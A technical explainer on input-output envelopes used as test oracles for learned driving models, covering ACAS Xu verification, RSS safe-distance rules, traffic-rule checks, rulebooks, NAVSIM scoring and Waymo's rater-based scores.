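# Input-output envelopes for testing learned perception and control models

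## What an input-output envelope is

An input-output envelope is a record of whether each possible output of a machine-learning model is accepted, rejected or undecided in a given situation. To test a model, an engineer runs it in the situations the envelope covers and looks up each output in the envelope. Engineers need such a record when they test models whose mistakes can injure people, such as the network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images or the software that chooses the car's path around them.

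### The oracle problem

Conventional software starts from a specification, such as a requirement that the brakes engage within a certain number of milliseconds. A programmer writes code to meet it, and a tester can trace each test back to a requirement. A learned model's behavior comes instead from a training procedure that adjusts its numerical weights, often millions of them, until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody can point to the weights that make the car stop for a child. Koopman (2018), a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, listed "no requirements" and "no design insight" among the difficulties of validating machine learning. In a 2017 keynote, *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, he said that in practice engineers usually know what a trained component will do with inputs it has already been given, but for at least some other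 inputs they find out only by trying them.

Testing a model on an input is useful only if the tester can recognise a right answer. Software testers call whatever decides if an output is right a test oracle. It may be a rule, a stored reference answer, a person or another model. For a program that sorts a list, the oracle is a one-line check that each item is no smaller than the one before. An oracle is harder to define for a car coming up behind a double-parked van, because one good driver waits and another pulls out and passes. A tester who used a recording of the first driver as the reference answer would fail the second. Somebody therefore has to decide before the test which outputs count as right, which is known as the oracle problem. An envelope is a way of putting that decision in writing.

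### Accepted, rejected and undecided outputs

Let S be the set of situations the envelope covers, and Y the set of all outputs the model can produce. For each situation s in S, the envelope contains an accepted set A(s) and a rejected set R(s), which are disjoint subsets of Y. The model f receives an observation x of s, such as a camera image, and returns f(x). The test passes if f(x) is in A(s) and fails if it is in R(s). If f(x) is in neither, the result is undecided and a person has to review it.

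An envelope can pass a bad output, which is called a false acceptance, or fail a good one, which is called a false rejection. An engineer can always reduce false acceptances by shrinking A(s), but some good outputs will then fail.

"Envelope" has other uses in engineering. A flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. Koopman's safety envelope is a boundary in the space of a vehicle's possible states, which simple conventional software monitors during the drive. The car may drive itself in a "safe" region, must start a failsafe action in an "unsafe" region, and needs human supervision in the gaps between them. In *Safety Envelope Testing*, the Alan Turing Institute uses the phrase for tests at the edges of a system's intended conditions, such as the worst weather or the poorest light. The input-output envelope differs from these because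 it pairs situations with outputs and serves as the answer key of a test. Like Koopman's envelope, it has a three-way division, and his rule for joining several partial envelopes also applies. An output is accepted only if every partial envelope accepts it, and rejected if any one of them rejects it.

### An envelope in full: ACAS Xu

The smallest useful example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its decisions in a 2-gigabyte table, then trained 45 small neural networks, totaling under 3 megabytes, to replace the table. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote down ten properties that a prototype of these networks should have and tried to prove them.

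Each network takes five numbers about the aircraft and an intruder, and returns a score for each of five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine possible values) determine which of the 45 networks is used. Under Property 1, the score for "clear of conflict" should stay low when the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft.

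| Quantity | Limit in property 1 |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | at least 55,947.691 ft (about 17 km) |
| Angle to the intruder | none |
| Intruder's heading | none |
| Own speed | at least 1,145 ft/s (about 349 m/s) |
| Intruder's speed | at most 60 ft/s (about 18 m/s) |
| Output: score for "clear of conflict" | at most 1,500 |

In the notation above, S is the box that the first five rows describe, A(s) is every set of five scores in which the "clear of conflict" score is 1,500 or less, and R(s) is every other set of scores, so none is undecided. A(s) is the same for every s in S. Katz and colleagues proved the property for 41 of the 45 networks. Their program ran out of time on the other four, so it neither proved nor disproved the property for them.

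Property 1 bounds only one of the five scores, so a network can satisfy it and still advise a turn. Property 2 was meant to be stricter. It required that, under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never be the worst of the five advisories. Of the 36 networks checked, 35 had at least one input that violated it. At least 31 networks (41 + 35 − 45) satisfied property 1 and violated property 2. Katz and colleagues report that the violations of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far off. So the 35 failures were false rejections caused by a mistake in the envelope. Property 8, which limits what one network may advise after a "weak left", caught a real fault. The solver found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, a discrepancy that simulations had also shown, and the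 remedy was to retrain the network. Both cases produced the same "fail" verdict, so telling the false rejections from the real fault required understanding the system.

### Testing and verification

Testing checks the model only in chosen situations, whereas verification proves that f(x) lies in A(s) for every situation in S. Before the networks existed, engineers had tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that no such number of tests can rule out a fault in a network whose inputs vary continuously. Tests can still limit the plausible failure rate. If n randomly drawn encounters all pass, then with 95% confidence the failure rate on encounters drawn in the same way is below roughly 3/n, or two in a million for 1.5 million encounters. This bound doesn't show where the remaining failures lie, and it no longer applies if the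 mix of encounters changes.

The proof works by searching for a violation. The networks consist of units called ReLUs, each of which passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once every unit is fixed to one of these two cases, the network reduces to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard procedure for such systems, can determine whether any input in the box yields a score above 1,500. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ ways of fixing them, too many to try. Reluplex therefore starts with values that may break the ReLU rule, corrects them one unit at a time, and splits the problem into a unit's two cases only after correcting that unit five times. Often, splitting on about a tenth of the units settled all the others. If Reluplex finds values that satisfy every constraint, they include an input that violates the property. If every branch ends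 in a contradiction, no such input exists, barring rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

Even so, property 1 took about 110 hours of computing and more than 1.5 million case divisions, although the networks were tiny by the standards of image recognition. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every network.

### Why a camera-based planner does not fit in a box

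Most self-driving systems divide the work between a perception model and a planner. The perception model turns camera images and other sensor readings into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and speeds. The planner uses that list to choose a trajectory, a path with its timing, for the next few seconds. Some newer planners take the camera images directly and do both jobs in one network. Nobody can specify such a planner the way Katz and colleagues specified ACAS Xu, and the first problem is specifying the inputs.

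The five inputs of ACAS Xu describe the situation directly through distance, angles and speeds. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, none of which is the distance to a pedestrian. If an engineer sets an upper and a lower limit for each pixel, the resulting box contains one picture and slightly brighter, darker or noisier copies of it. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally-robust at an input if no change of up to δ in each number alters the winning output, and they proved this for several inputs of an ACAS Xu network. For a camera image, such a proof would show that small disturbances don't change the output, but not that the output was correct. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) proposes a similar framework for convolutional networks, which are common in image processing. Even with a much faster solver, someone would still have to define which images to cover,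 and there is no formula for "all images of a pedestrian in the rain at night".

Acceptable outputs are no easier to specify. If the double-parked van from the earlier example is on an otherwise empty two-way street, the car can stop behind it or pass it with a wide gap, but a trajectory halfway between those two would hit the corner of the van. The accepted set therefore has separate pieces, and upper and lower limits on each coordinate can't include both pieces without also including the crash between them. The accepted set also depends on the situation. If a car is coming the other way, passing is rejected. If the centre line is solid and the road is clear, the people writing the envelope may disagree about whether passing is acceptable, and can leave it undecided.

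For these reasons a planner's envelope is organised by scenario. A scenario is a description of the road, the conditions, the other road users and how they move. A recording or a simulator turns this description into the images or object lists that the model receives. The outer limit of S is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the makers intend the system to work, such as certain roads, weather, speeds and hours. Within the ODD, some accepted sets can come from formal rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes as commonsense driving rules turned into mathematical statements. Others depend on human judgement about particular trajectories.

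A tester can run the planner against the envelope in two ways. In an open-loop test, the planner receives recorded data and the tester judges its trajectory, but the planner's choice does not affect the rest of the recording. In a closed-loop test, the trajectory moves the vehicle, in a simulator or on a road, which changes what the cameras see next. Open-loop tests are cheaper and use real sensor data, but they cannot show how small errors build up, so a planner whose outputs all pass may still crash the vehicle during a drive.

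### Letting AI draft the specification and people audit it

Writing accepted sets by hand for thousands of scenarios is slow, and several groups have proposed that AI systems draft them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods with three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The paper ranks specifications from level 0 (none) to level 7 (everything humans might want, in all contexts). Hand-written requirements for limited properties, such as those for ACAS Xu, belong at level 3. At level 5, AI systems synthesise the parts of the specification and humans audit all of them. The paper also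 suggests using AI to criticise a proposed specification, or to find cases where two candidate specifications differ so that reviewers can concentrate on those cases. Its sketch for self-driving cars combines a ranked set of driving rules with a world model made of scenarios, and adds a smaller core specification for a backup system that takes over when the car leaves those scenarios.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built a funding programme on similar ideas. Its first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed that AI "copilots" write the mathematical models together with experts in the field, and that teams of humans audit the result. It also notes a limit that applies to every input-output envelope: a specification that refers only to a system's inputs and outputs cannot define physical safety, because connecting an output to a harm requires a model of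 the system's surroundings. In driving tests, that model is a closed-loop simulator, which may contain errors. ARIA (2025) later reported that it had stopped the selection for the branch that was to demonstrate a learned controller with verified safety bounds, and the *Safeguarded AI* programme page now puts tools for mathematical assurance and their use in cybersecurity first. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit founded in 2023 to build tools on the same architecture, also works mainly on software. In *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, it calls for tools that generate specifications from ordinary language and help people compare them and find their edge cases. Schmidt Sciences lists a project with Atlas Computing to build such a tool for computer code (*Evan Miyazono*).

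These are all plans for writing specifications. None of these groups has reported an audited envelope for a driving model, and a guarantee is even further off. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, whereas running a planner through chosen or automatically varied scenarios reaches levels 1 to 4. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps still holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A planner that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so even if ε is one in a million, the bound for the whole hour is only about 96.5%. For now, envelope testing can adopt the proposal's division of labour, in which AI drafts specifications and humans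 audit them.

### The steps of the task

1. The developers fix the ODD and decide which outputs the envelope will judge: the planner's trajectories, the perception model's object lists, or both.
2. They write rules where rules will do. Where they will not, raters (people with training in the task) score or label example trajectories, and the developers derive accepted sets from the scores.
3. For the perception model, they work out how large an error in position, speed or detection the rest of the system can tolerate.
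4. AI tools propose further scenarios, above all from the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together are not.
5. An AI judge, often a vision-language model that reads both images and text, proposes verdicts on outputs that the rules and ratings leave open.
6. People check the proposed scenarios and verdicts, correct them, and estimate how many false acceptances and false rejections remain.
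7. Testers run the model, open-loop and closed-loop, and trace each failure to the model, the simulator or the envelope.
8. They measure coverage, which is how much of the defined space of situations the test set reaches.
9. Someone with the authority to do so decides if the evidence is enough for release, and what the vehicles then meet on the road goes back into the envelope.

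## Writing a planner's envelope as rules

A driving rule can become part of an envelope once a program can check whether a trajectory obeys it. For a speed limit, the program compares the planned speed at each moment with the limit on that stretch of road. The same check works in scenarios that no engineer thought of, so a few rules can replace a great many stored answers. Keeping a safe distance is harder to check, because the program needs a minimum distance in metres, which depends on how fast both cars are going.

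### The RSS following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), provides a formula for that distance. The three researchers developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, because they thought nobody could prove a car safe by mileage. They put human driving at about one fatal accident per million hours and wanted self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. They estimated that demonstrating this would take some 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

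They began instead with the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They turned it into five rules. A car must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is limited, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

For two cars travelling the same way in one lane, the smallest safe gap is

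d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if this comes out negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | speed of the rear car | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| v_f | speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | weakest braking of the rear car after the response time | 4 or 6 m/s² |
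| b_max | hardest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

The formula covers the worst case that these limits allow, in which the front car suddenly brakes at b_max while the rear car speeds up for ρ seconds before it reacts, and then brakes only at b_min. With b_min = 4, the rear car travels 10.25 m before it starts to brake and 55.1 m while braking. The front car travels 25 m before it stops, so the gap has to be at least 40.4 m. With b_min = 6, the rear car's braking distance falls to 36.75 m and the required gap to 22.0 m. Comparing stopping distances is enough because, as long as b_min is smaller than b_max, the gap is narrowest either at the start or once both cars have stopped.

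A gap shorter than d may not be the planner's fault, since another car may just have cut in. RSS labels the situation dangerous and prescribes a "proper response". For the first ρ seconds, the car may accelerate at no more than a. After that, until the gap is safe again, it must brake at b_min or harder, or stay stopped if it has come to a stop. In a dangerous situation, the accepted set A(s) contains the trajectories that stay within these limits, and R(s) contains all the others. The rule rejects no trajectories while the gap stays safe.

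Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car responding this way never hits the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. The car starts in a safe situation, and each time the gap becomes dangerous, the response brings the car to a safe gap or a standstill without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the same property for motion along the lane, done with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, which checks each step.

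### Who chooses the parameters

Suppose a plan keeps the car 30 m behind another car, with both at 20 m/s. An envelope with b_min = 4 rejects this plan, but one with b_min = 6 accepts it in the same traffic.

The value of b_max is harder to settle, because the rear car can't measure how hard the front car can brake. Raising b_max from 8 to 10 m/s² increases the 40.4 m gap to 45.4 m. If b_max were infinite, the front car could stop instantly and the gap would have to be 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that traffic could not flow normally if every car kept such distances. A low b_max makes the car usable, but its guarantee fails more often. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads and for human and robotic drivers. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, treats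 the boundary between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022 by the engineers' association IEEE, addresses part of this problem. For common scenarios, such as following another road user or meeting a pedestrian at a crossing, it lists the assumptions about other people's behaviour that a safety model must include. In the first scenario, a developer must assume a maximum for how hard the road user ahead will brake. Slides from shortly before publication show that maximum as a symbol without a value (IEEE, 2022).

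The slides do mention two numbers from existing regulation. The UN rules for automated lane keeping count a manoeuvre as an emergency if the system has to brake harder than 5 m/s², and German rules let a system assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². The published pedestrian speeds in the slides range from averages of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s at crossings to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across a junction, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. A developer who used that maximum as the limit would have to assume that a person 5 m from the lane could be in it 0.4 seconds later.

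Developers still have to choose the values and justify them. A later guide, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to find and validate them. IEEE's working group also notes that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and that following it does not guarantee a safe system. IEEE lists a 2025 amendment as approved, also as a minimum set of assumptions.

### Checking a rule on a simulated drive

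Under the following rule, what a car must do depends on how long ago the gap became unsafe. Engineers often write rules of this kind in signal temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Fainekos (2023), in *Testing “it” in an open world assumption*, a talk on research at Toyota, gives a formula for the rule. Without its conditions on the front car, it looks like this:

G( (safe ∧ X ¬safe) → X P )

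P = ( safe R[0, ρ) acceleration ≤ a ) ∧ ( safe R[ρ, ∞) braking ≥ b_min )

G means "at every moment of the drive" and X means "at the next recorded moment". The symbols ∧, ¬ and → mean "and", "not" and "implies". R, for "release", means that the condition on its right must hold throughout the time interval, unless the condition on its left becomes true first. In words, whenever the gap goes from safe to unsafe, the car must accelerate at no more than a for ρ seconds and then brake at b_min or harder, until the gap is safe again.

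A program can evaluate the formula on the log of a drive and return a pass or fail along with a margin, called robustness. Suppose ρ = 0.5 s and b_min = 4 m/s², and 3 seconds into the drive a van cuts in and leaves an unsafe gap. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² from 3.5 seconds on, it meets the braking condition with a margin of 1 m/s². If the braking drops to 3 m/s² while the gap is still unsafe, the margin is −1 m/s² and the drive fails. Testers can also search for failures by changing the scenario to lower the margin.

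Formulas can miss cases, just as programs can. The one above applies only when a safe gap turns unsafe, so a drive that begins with an unsafe gap passes no matter what the car does. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2020) adds a clause for that case and others for sideways distance, and tries the result on simulated drives.

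Hekmatnejad and colleagues' car had a camera, lidar (a laser scanner) and radar, and drove for ten seconds at a time on a straight three-lane highway while two other cars manoeuvred at random. In test 131 it accelerated at the start, then detected the car ahead and braked. The program marked the drive as a failure and identified the cause as too much acceleration during the response time. They checked every drive against both RSS and a simpler rule that required a fixed minimum distance from the other cars.

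| How they chose the drives | Drives | Failed RSS | Failed the distance rule | Failed only the distance rule | Failed only RSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 229 (23%) | 594 (59%) | 384 | 19 |
| By searching for breaches of the distance rule | 1,000 | 594 (59%) | 980 (98%) | 406 | 20 |
| By searching for breaches of RSS | 350 | 58 (17%) | 300 (86%) | 243 | 1 |

Fainekos's slides give the same percentages to within a point. Hekmatnejad and colleagues consider the 384 random drives that failed only the distance rule meaningless as tests, because the car had met its RSS obligations. They consider the 19 that failed only RSS potentially dangerous drives that the distance rule missed. If RSS is right, the distance rule produced 384 false rejections and 19 false acceptances. But they report no comparison with human raters or any other oracle, so the counts measure only how often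 the two envelopes disagree. The results are also weak evidence for the search method, because the search for RSS breaches had a lower failure rate than random choice.

The study's published parameters also violate a condition of the formula for d, which is valid only if b_max is larger than b_min. The table lists b_min as 4 m/s² and b_max as 2.5 m/s². With those values and the study's ρ of 0.5 s and a of 4.5 m/s², the formula gives a safe gap of zero for two cars at 20 m/s. The rear car would need about 5 m to avoid a front car braking at 2.5 m/s². Hekmatnejad and colleagues warn that they chose parameter values for demonstration. But if the simulations used the printed values, the RSS envelope was too lenient in some situations, and a few of the 384 "meaningless" failures may have been real.

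### Turning a highway code into checks

RSS has little on the ordinary rules of the road, such as signalling or using roundabouts. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the rules of the UK Highway Code as database queries to run on the log of a drive. One example query checks that a car leaving a highway had its indicator on continuously for the previous five seconds.

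Most rules need more interpretation than that. Under Rule 163, drivers should not get too close to the vehicle they intend to overtake, but the rule gives no distance. Harper and colleagues chose the car's stopping distance and required it at every moment when the car overlaps the centre line. The formula they fitted to the Highway Code's table of stopping distances gives about 43 m at 20 m/s. RSS with b_min = 6 would require a similar distance, 47.0 m, from a parked vehicle at the same speed.

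The Highway Code has several hundred rules, and Harper and colleagues estimate that a single rule may need five to ten separate checks. Outside observers cannot check clauses about the driver's thinking, such as the advice not to assume that there is room to follow another overtaking vehicle. Other checks depend on the car's intended manoeuvre, which the program has to infer. A program written for a relaxed overtake with wide gaps may wrongly reject a brisker one. Harper and colleagues found no way to verify a translated rule other than human review. In his master's thesis, *Formal Falsification Criteria as a Basis for Behavior Planning*, Hülsmann (2021) had similar trouble with a machine-readable description of the legal limits on each stretch of road, and could not fully formalise two of the six criteria he extracted.

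### When rules conflict

If the envelope accepts only trajectories that satisfy every rule, a long list of rules may leave no acceptable trajectory. In the earlier example of the double-parked van and the solid centre line, the car breaks a rule about making progress if it waits, crosses the line if it passes with a wide gap, and comes too close to the van if it squeezes past inside its lane.

RSS is designed to avoid such contradictions in its own rules. The car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each neighbouring car and obeys the strictest. This works because the duties never require opposite actions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if RSS also obliged a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a car in the middle of a queue might have to accelerate and brake at once. Rules in a full set of traffic rules can conflict, so developers need a way to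 decide which one takes priority.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a method, used at the self-driving company nuTonomy, for specifying a car's behavior with a set of rules called a rulebook. Each rule assigns a trajectory a number, which is zero if the trajectory keeps the rule and grows with the size of the violation. The developers rank the rules by priority but may leave some pairs unranked. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better.

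In the van example, suppose the developers rank collisions first, then clearance, then the solid line, then progress. Waiting beats passing because it does better on the line, which ranks above progress, so the car will wait for as long as the van stays there. If progress ranks above the line, the car passes with a wide gap. Squeezing past is still worse because clearance ranks above both. If the developers don't rank the line and progress against each other, neither waiting nor passing beats the other.

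A rulebook only orders trajectories, so the developers still need a cut-off to get an envelope. They could accept every trajectory that no available alternative beats, or send the unranked cases to reviewers as undecided. They also have to define each violation carefully, because if going one centimetre over the line counts as a violation, it outweighs an hour of waiting under the first ranking.

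Other developers combine the rules into a weighted score. NAVSIM, a benchmark that Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests planners on recorded sensor data. Its second version scores each planned trajectory with the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS):

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

| Sub-score | What it measures | Role |
|---|---|---|
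| NC | no collision for which the car is at fault | multiplier |
| DAC | staying on the drivable area | multiplier |
| DDC | not driving against the traffic | multiplier |
| TLC | obeying traffic lights | multiplier |
| TTC | enough time left before a possible collision | weight 5 |
| EP | progress along the route | weight 5 |
| LK | keeping to the lane | weight 2 |
| HC | comfort, given the car's recent motion | weight 2 |
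| EC | comfort across successive plans | weight 2 |

Every sub-score lies between 0 and 1. A zero on any multiplier makes the total zero, so a planner that runs a red light can't make up for it with a smooth ride. The remaining five sub-scores can compensate for one another. A planner that stands still on a clear road but does everything else perfectly scores 11/16, or about 0.69. So does a planner that makes full progress but leaves too little time before a possible collision. No cut-off on the total can accept one and reject the other, but a rulebook that puts time to collision above progress would rank the stationary planner higher.

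NAVSIM also has a remedy for rules that are too strict. If the human driver in the recording scored zero on a sub-score, the planner gets full marks for it. This prevents a false rejection when any driver would have to cross the line to get past a van, but it also gives the planner full marks for the same failure when the human simply drove badly. Somebody also had to choose the weights, and nothing in the formula ensures that its scores match how people would judge the same trajectories.

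### Can rules capture driving at all?

In 2024 David Manheim, who researches risks from AI, used RSS to argue that formal guarantees can work in the physical world. Under his proposal, engineers would build on an operating-system kernel with proven properties and measure the failure rates of the sensors. A neural network could drive the car, while a small piece of verified code blocked any output that broke the RSS rules. He argued that, if the assumptions hold, the risk of such a car causing a crash has a known bound. He did not claim that this would make AI systems safe in general.

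Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, objected that RSS is a proof about a toy world. Manheim had originally written that cars following RSS would only have accidents if their sensors were wrong. Habryka listed other ways to crash: the road may be more slippery than the system estimates, the software may misread the road layout, or an obstacle may force the car out of its marked lane. His main objection was that RSS doesn't deal with pedestrians. Manheim pointed to the RSS paper's section on pedestrians, but Habryka called it cursory because it assumes that they follow the rules too. He thought a car could satisfy every formula and still drive recklessly among people who don't.

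Manheim corrected "have" accidents to "cause" accidents and added exceptions for cases such as pedestrians who jump out in front of the car. In defense of the paper, he noted that it gives pedestrians priority on residential streets and requires a car to be able to stay at least 50 cm away from them, even after its response time. He said slippery roads were a matter for ordinary reliability engineering. He also argued that nobody expects a human driver to avoid every pedestrian who breaks the rules, and that a system could rule out all harm around it only by controlling everyone else.

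Habryka was right about the original sentence, as Manheim conceded in a correction, but wrong that RSS leaves pedestrians out. They still dispute whether the assumptions fit real streets well enough for the guarantee to be worth having, and neither offered data on that. The pedestrian speeds in IEEE's slides suggest that a good fit will be difficult to achieve. If the assumed maximum speed is low, some runners will exceed it, and if it is high, the car can hardly move near a pavement.

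Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, objected more generally that a planner can act cautiously only if the perception model can detect when its output is uncertain. He considers this problem solved for situations like those in the training data. To detect new situations, the network's internal representation would have to separate them from familiar ones, and he believes nobody can guarantee that it will. Predicting movement has the same weakness, since toddlers, kangaroos and riders of newly invented scooters all move differently. He concluded that safety in an open world cannot be proved, and that organisations have to maintain it after deployment by investigating anomalies and near misses.

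Manheim agreed with the general claim but held that it doesn't affect his narrower claim about not causing crashes. He also adopted Dietterich's suggestion to describe the result as provable safety "modulo assumptions", with progress measured by how far the assumptions shrink. Yet the narrower claim also depends on perception, because a car cannot keep its distance from something it fails to detect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues try to limit this risk with at least two independent sensing systems for every object. That helps only if at least one system detects an unfamiliar object. Dietterich gave reasons to think a guarantee is impossible but didn't prove it.

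Two engineering projects show some of what rules can achieve in practice. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, König, Heinzemann and colleagues applied model checking, a search through every state a system can reach, to a highway planner that Bosch and Volkswagen's software company Cariad were developing. They found two safety-relevant faults in intermediate versions. Their model assumed perfect perception and three straight lanes of one-way traffic. It also allowed only behaviour by other cars that the tested car could survive by staying in its lane and braking immediately at up to 8 m/s². The planner was conventional C++ code, which is much easier to analyse than a neural network.

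The other project, *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), tested something close to Manheim's gate. One objection to the gate was that it would either restrict the car too much to drive well or let through actions that nobody had proved safe. *SafetyNet* put a layer of rules behind a planner trained on 300 hours of human driving. The layer rejected trajectories that were physically infeasible, broke traffic law or came too close to the predicted positions of other road users, and substituted the most similar trajectory that passed. The table gives events per 1,000 miles of closed-loop simulation.

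| Event | Learned planner alone | With the rule layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much slower than the human had | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Both parts of the objection were partly right, since the car became more hesitant and some collisions remained. Still, a 95% reduction is a large gain from a few simple rules, and it didn't require a complete specification of driving. An envelope can use rules in the same limited way if its writers record the assumptions behind each one. When a scenario breaks an assumption, such as when a pedestrian runs faster than the limit, the rule should return "undecided" and leave the trajectory to human raters.

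## Building a planner's envelope from rated trajectories

Raters can judge trajectories that no rule covers, but they cannot score every trajectory a planner might produce. They can score a few in each scenario, and a formula can extend those scores to similar trajectories. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo did this for a public dataset of rare situations.

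The dataset has 4,021 recorded 20-second segments. A planner receives images from eight cameras, the car's movements over the past four seconds and a route command (left, right or straight on), and returns the car's positions for the next five seconds. Waymo released 2,037 segments for training and 479 for validation. The other 1,505 are test segments. Waymo keeps their ends hidden and uses them to score entries on a public leaderboard. Only the validation and test segments have ratings.

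### Finding rare situations in the logs

Waymo's engineers searched their driving logs for eleven types of scenario, such as construction zones, cut-ins and debris on the road. Most of the search rules relied on labels that software had already attached to the logs, including detected objects, their tracks and their predicted movements. The rules for cyclists, for example, matched groups of cyclists or a cyclist losing control near the car. For a type called Spotlight, Google's language model Gemini searched for unusual objects, and people selected the hard cases.

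In a case study on 6,391,012 miles of logs, the automatic search returned 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, roughly 2,070 miles or 0.03% of the total. Waymo's challenge page, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives the frequency as 0.003%, which doesn't fit these mileages. This kind of search probably misses some of the situations that matter most for perception, because its rules can't match an object that Waymo's software failed to label.

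### Choosing the moment and the trajectories

A rater first watches the whole segment and decides what the car should do. The rater then picks the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the event is visible and the car has to make a decision. Waymo also instructs raters to choose a frame in which the car has already begun to respond, for instance by braking. Xu and colleagues say this avoids a bias from the car's motion history. But the planner receives that history too, so the first moments of braking may reveal part of the correct response. The test then can't show whether the planner would have noticed the hazard by itself.

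Next, a motion-prediction model such as Wayformer proposes up to 64 trajectories starting at the critical moment. Software groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, then takes a varied sample from each group, often the leftmost, middle and rightmost. That usually leaves fewer than 12. Raters choose three of these. At least one must be appropriate driving, and the other two should show different behaviour and may be worse.

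The raters see each trajectory plotted among the recorded movements of the other road users. They start from 10 points and deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They may deduct more when a trajectory has several faults. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum score for a safe and feasible trajectory, and the best of the three never scored below 6.

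The fixed deductions don't fit this minimum well. Collisions and near misses both come under safety, so a trajectory whose only fault is a collision would lose 2 points and score 8. A rater might well deduct more, but the published rules allow extra deductions only when a trajectory has several faults. NAVSIM's formula avoids this problem by multiplying the score by zero after an at-fault collision. Developers who use deductions could have raters record collisions separately, then reject any trajectory with a collision, whatever its score.

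### The Rater Feedback Score

The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) uses the three scored trajectories as references. Xu and colleagues draw a rectangle, called a trust region, around the car's position on each reference at 3 seconds and at 5 seconds. A planner's trajectory that puts the car inside the rectangle gets the reference's full score for that time. Each rectangle is four times as long in the direction of travel as it is wide. Waymo says the extra length is there because depth is hard to judge from camera images.

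The limits also depend on v, the reference's speed at the start in metres per second:

scale(v) = 0.5 + 0.5 (v − 1.4) / 9.6 for speeds from 1.4 to 11 m/s

Below 1.4 m/s the scale is 0.5, and from 11 m/s upwards it is 1. Outside the rectangle, the score falls off exponentially:

score = s × 0.1^(m − 1)

Here s is the reference's rating, and m is the larger of the lengthways and sideways errors after each is divided by its limit. Xu and colleagues take the highest score from any reference at each of the two times, average the two scores, and raise any average below 4 to 4.

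Suppose a reference trajectory has a rating of 10 and starts at 5 m/s, which makes the scale 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.6 / 9.6 = 0.6875. A plan stays within the sideways limits but is 4.125 m off along the road at 3 seconds and 4.0 m off at 5 seconds.

| | At 3 seconds | At 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways limit at full scale | 1.0 m | 1.8 m |
| Lengthways limit at full scale | 4.0 m | 7.2 m |
| Sideways limit at 5 m/s | 0.69 m | 1.24 m |
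| Lengthways limit at 5 m/s | 2.75 m | 4.95 m |
| Lengthways error of the plan | 4.125 m | 4.0 m |
| m | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| Score | 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.16 | 10 |

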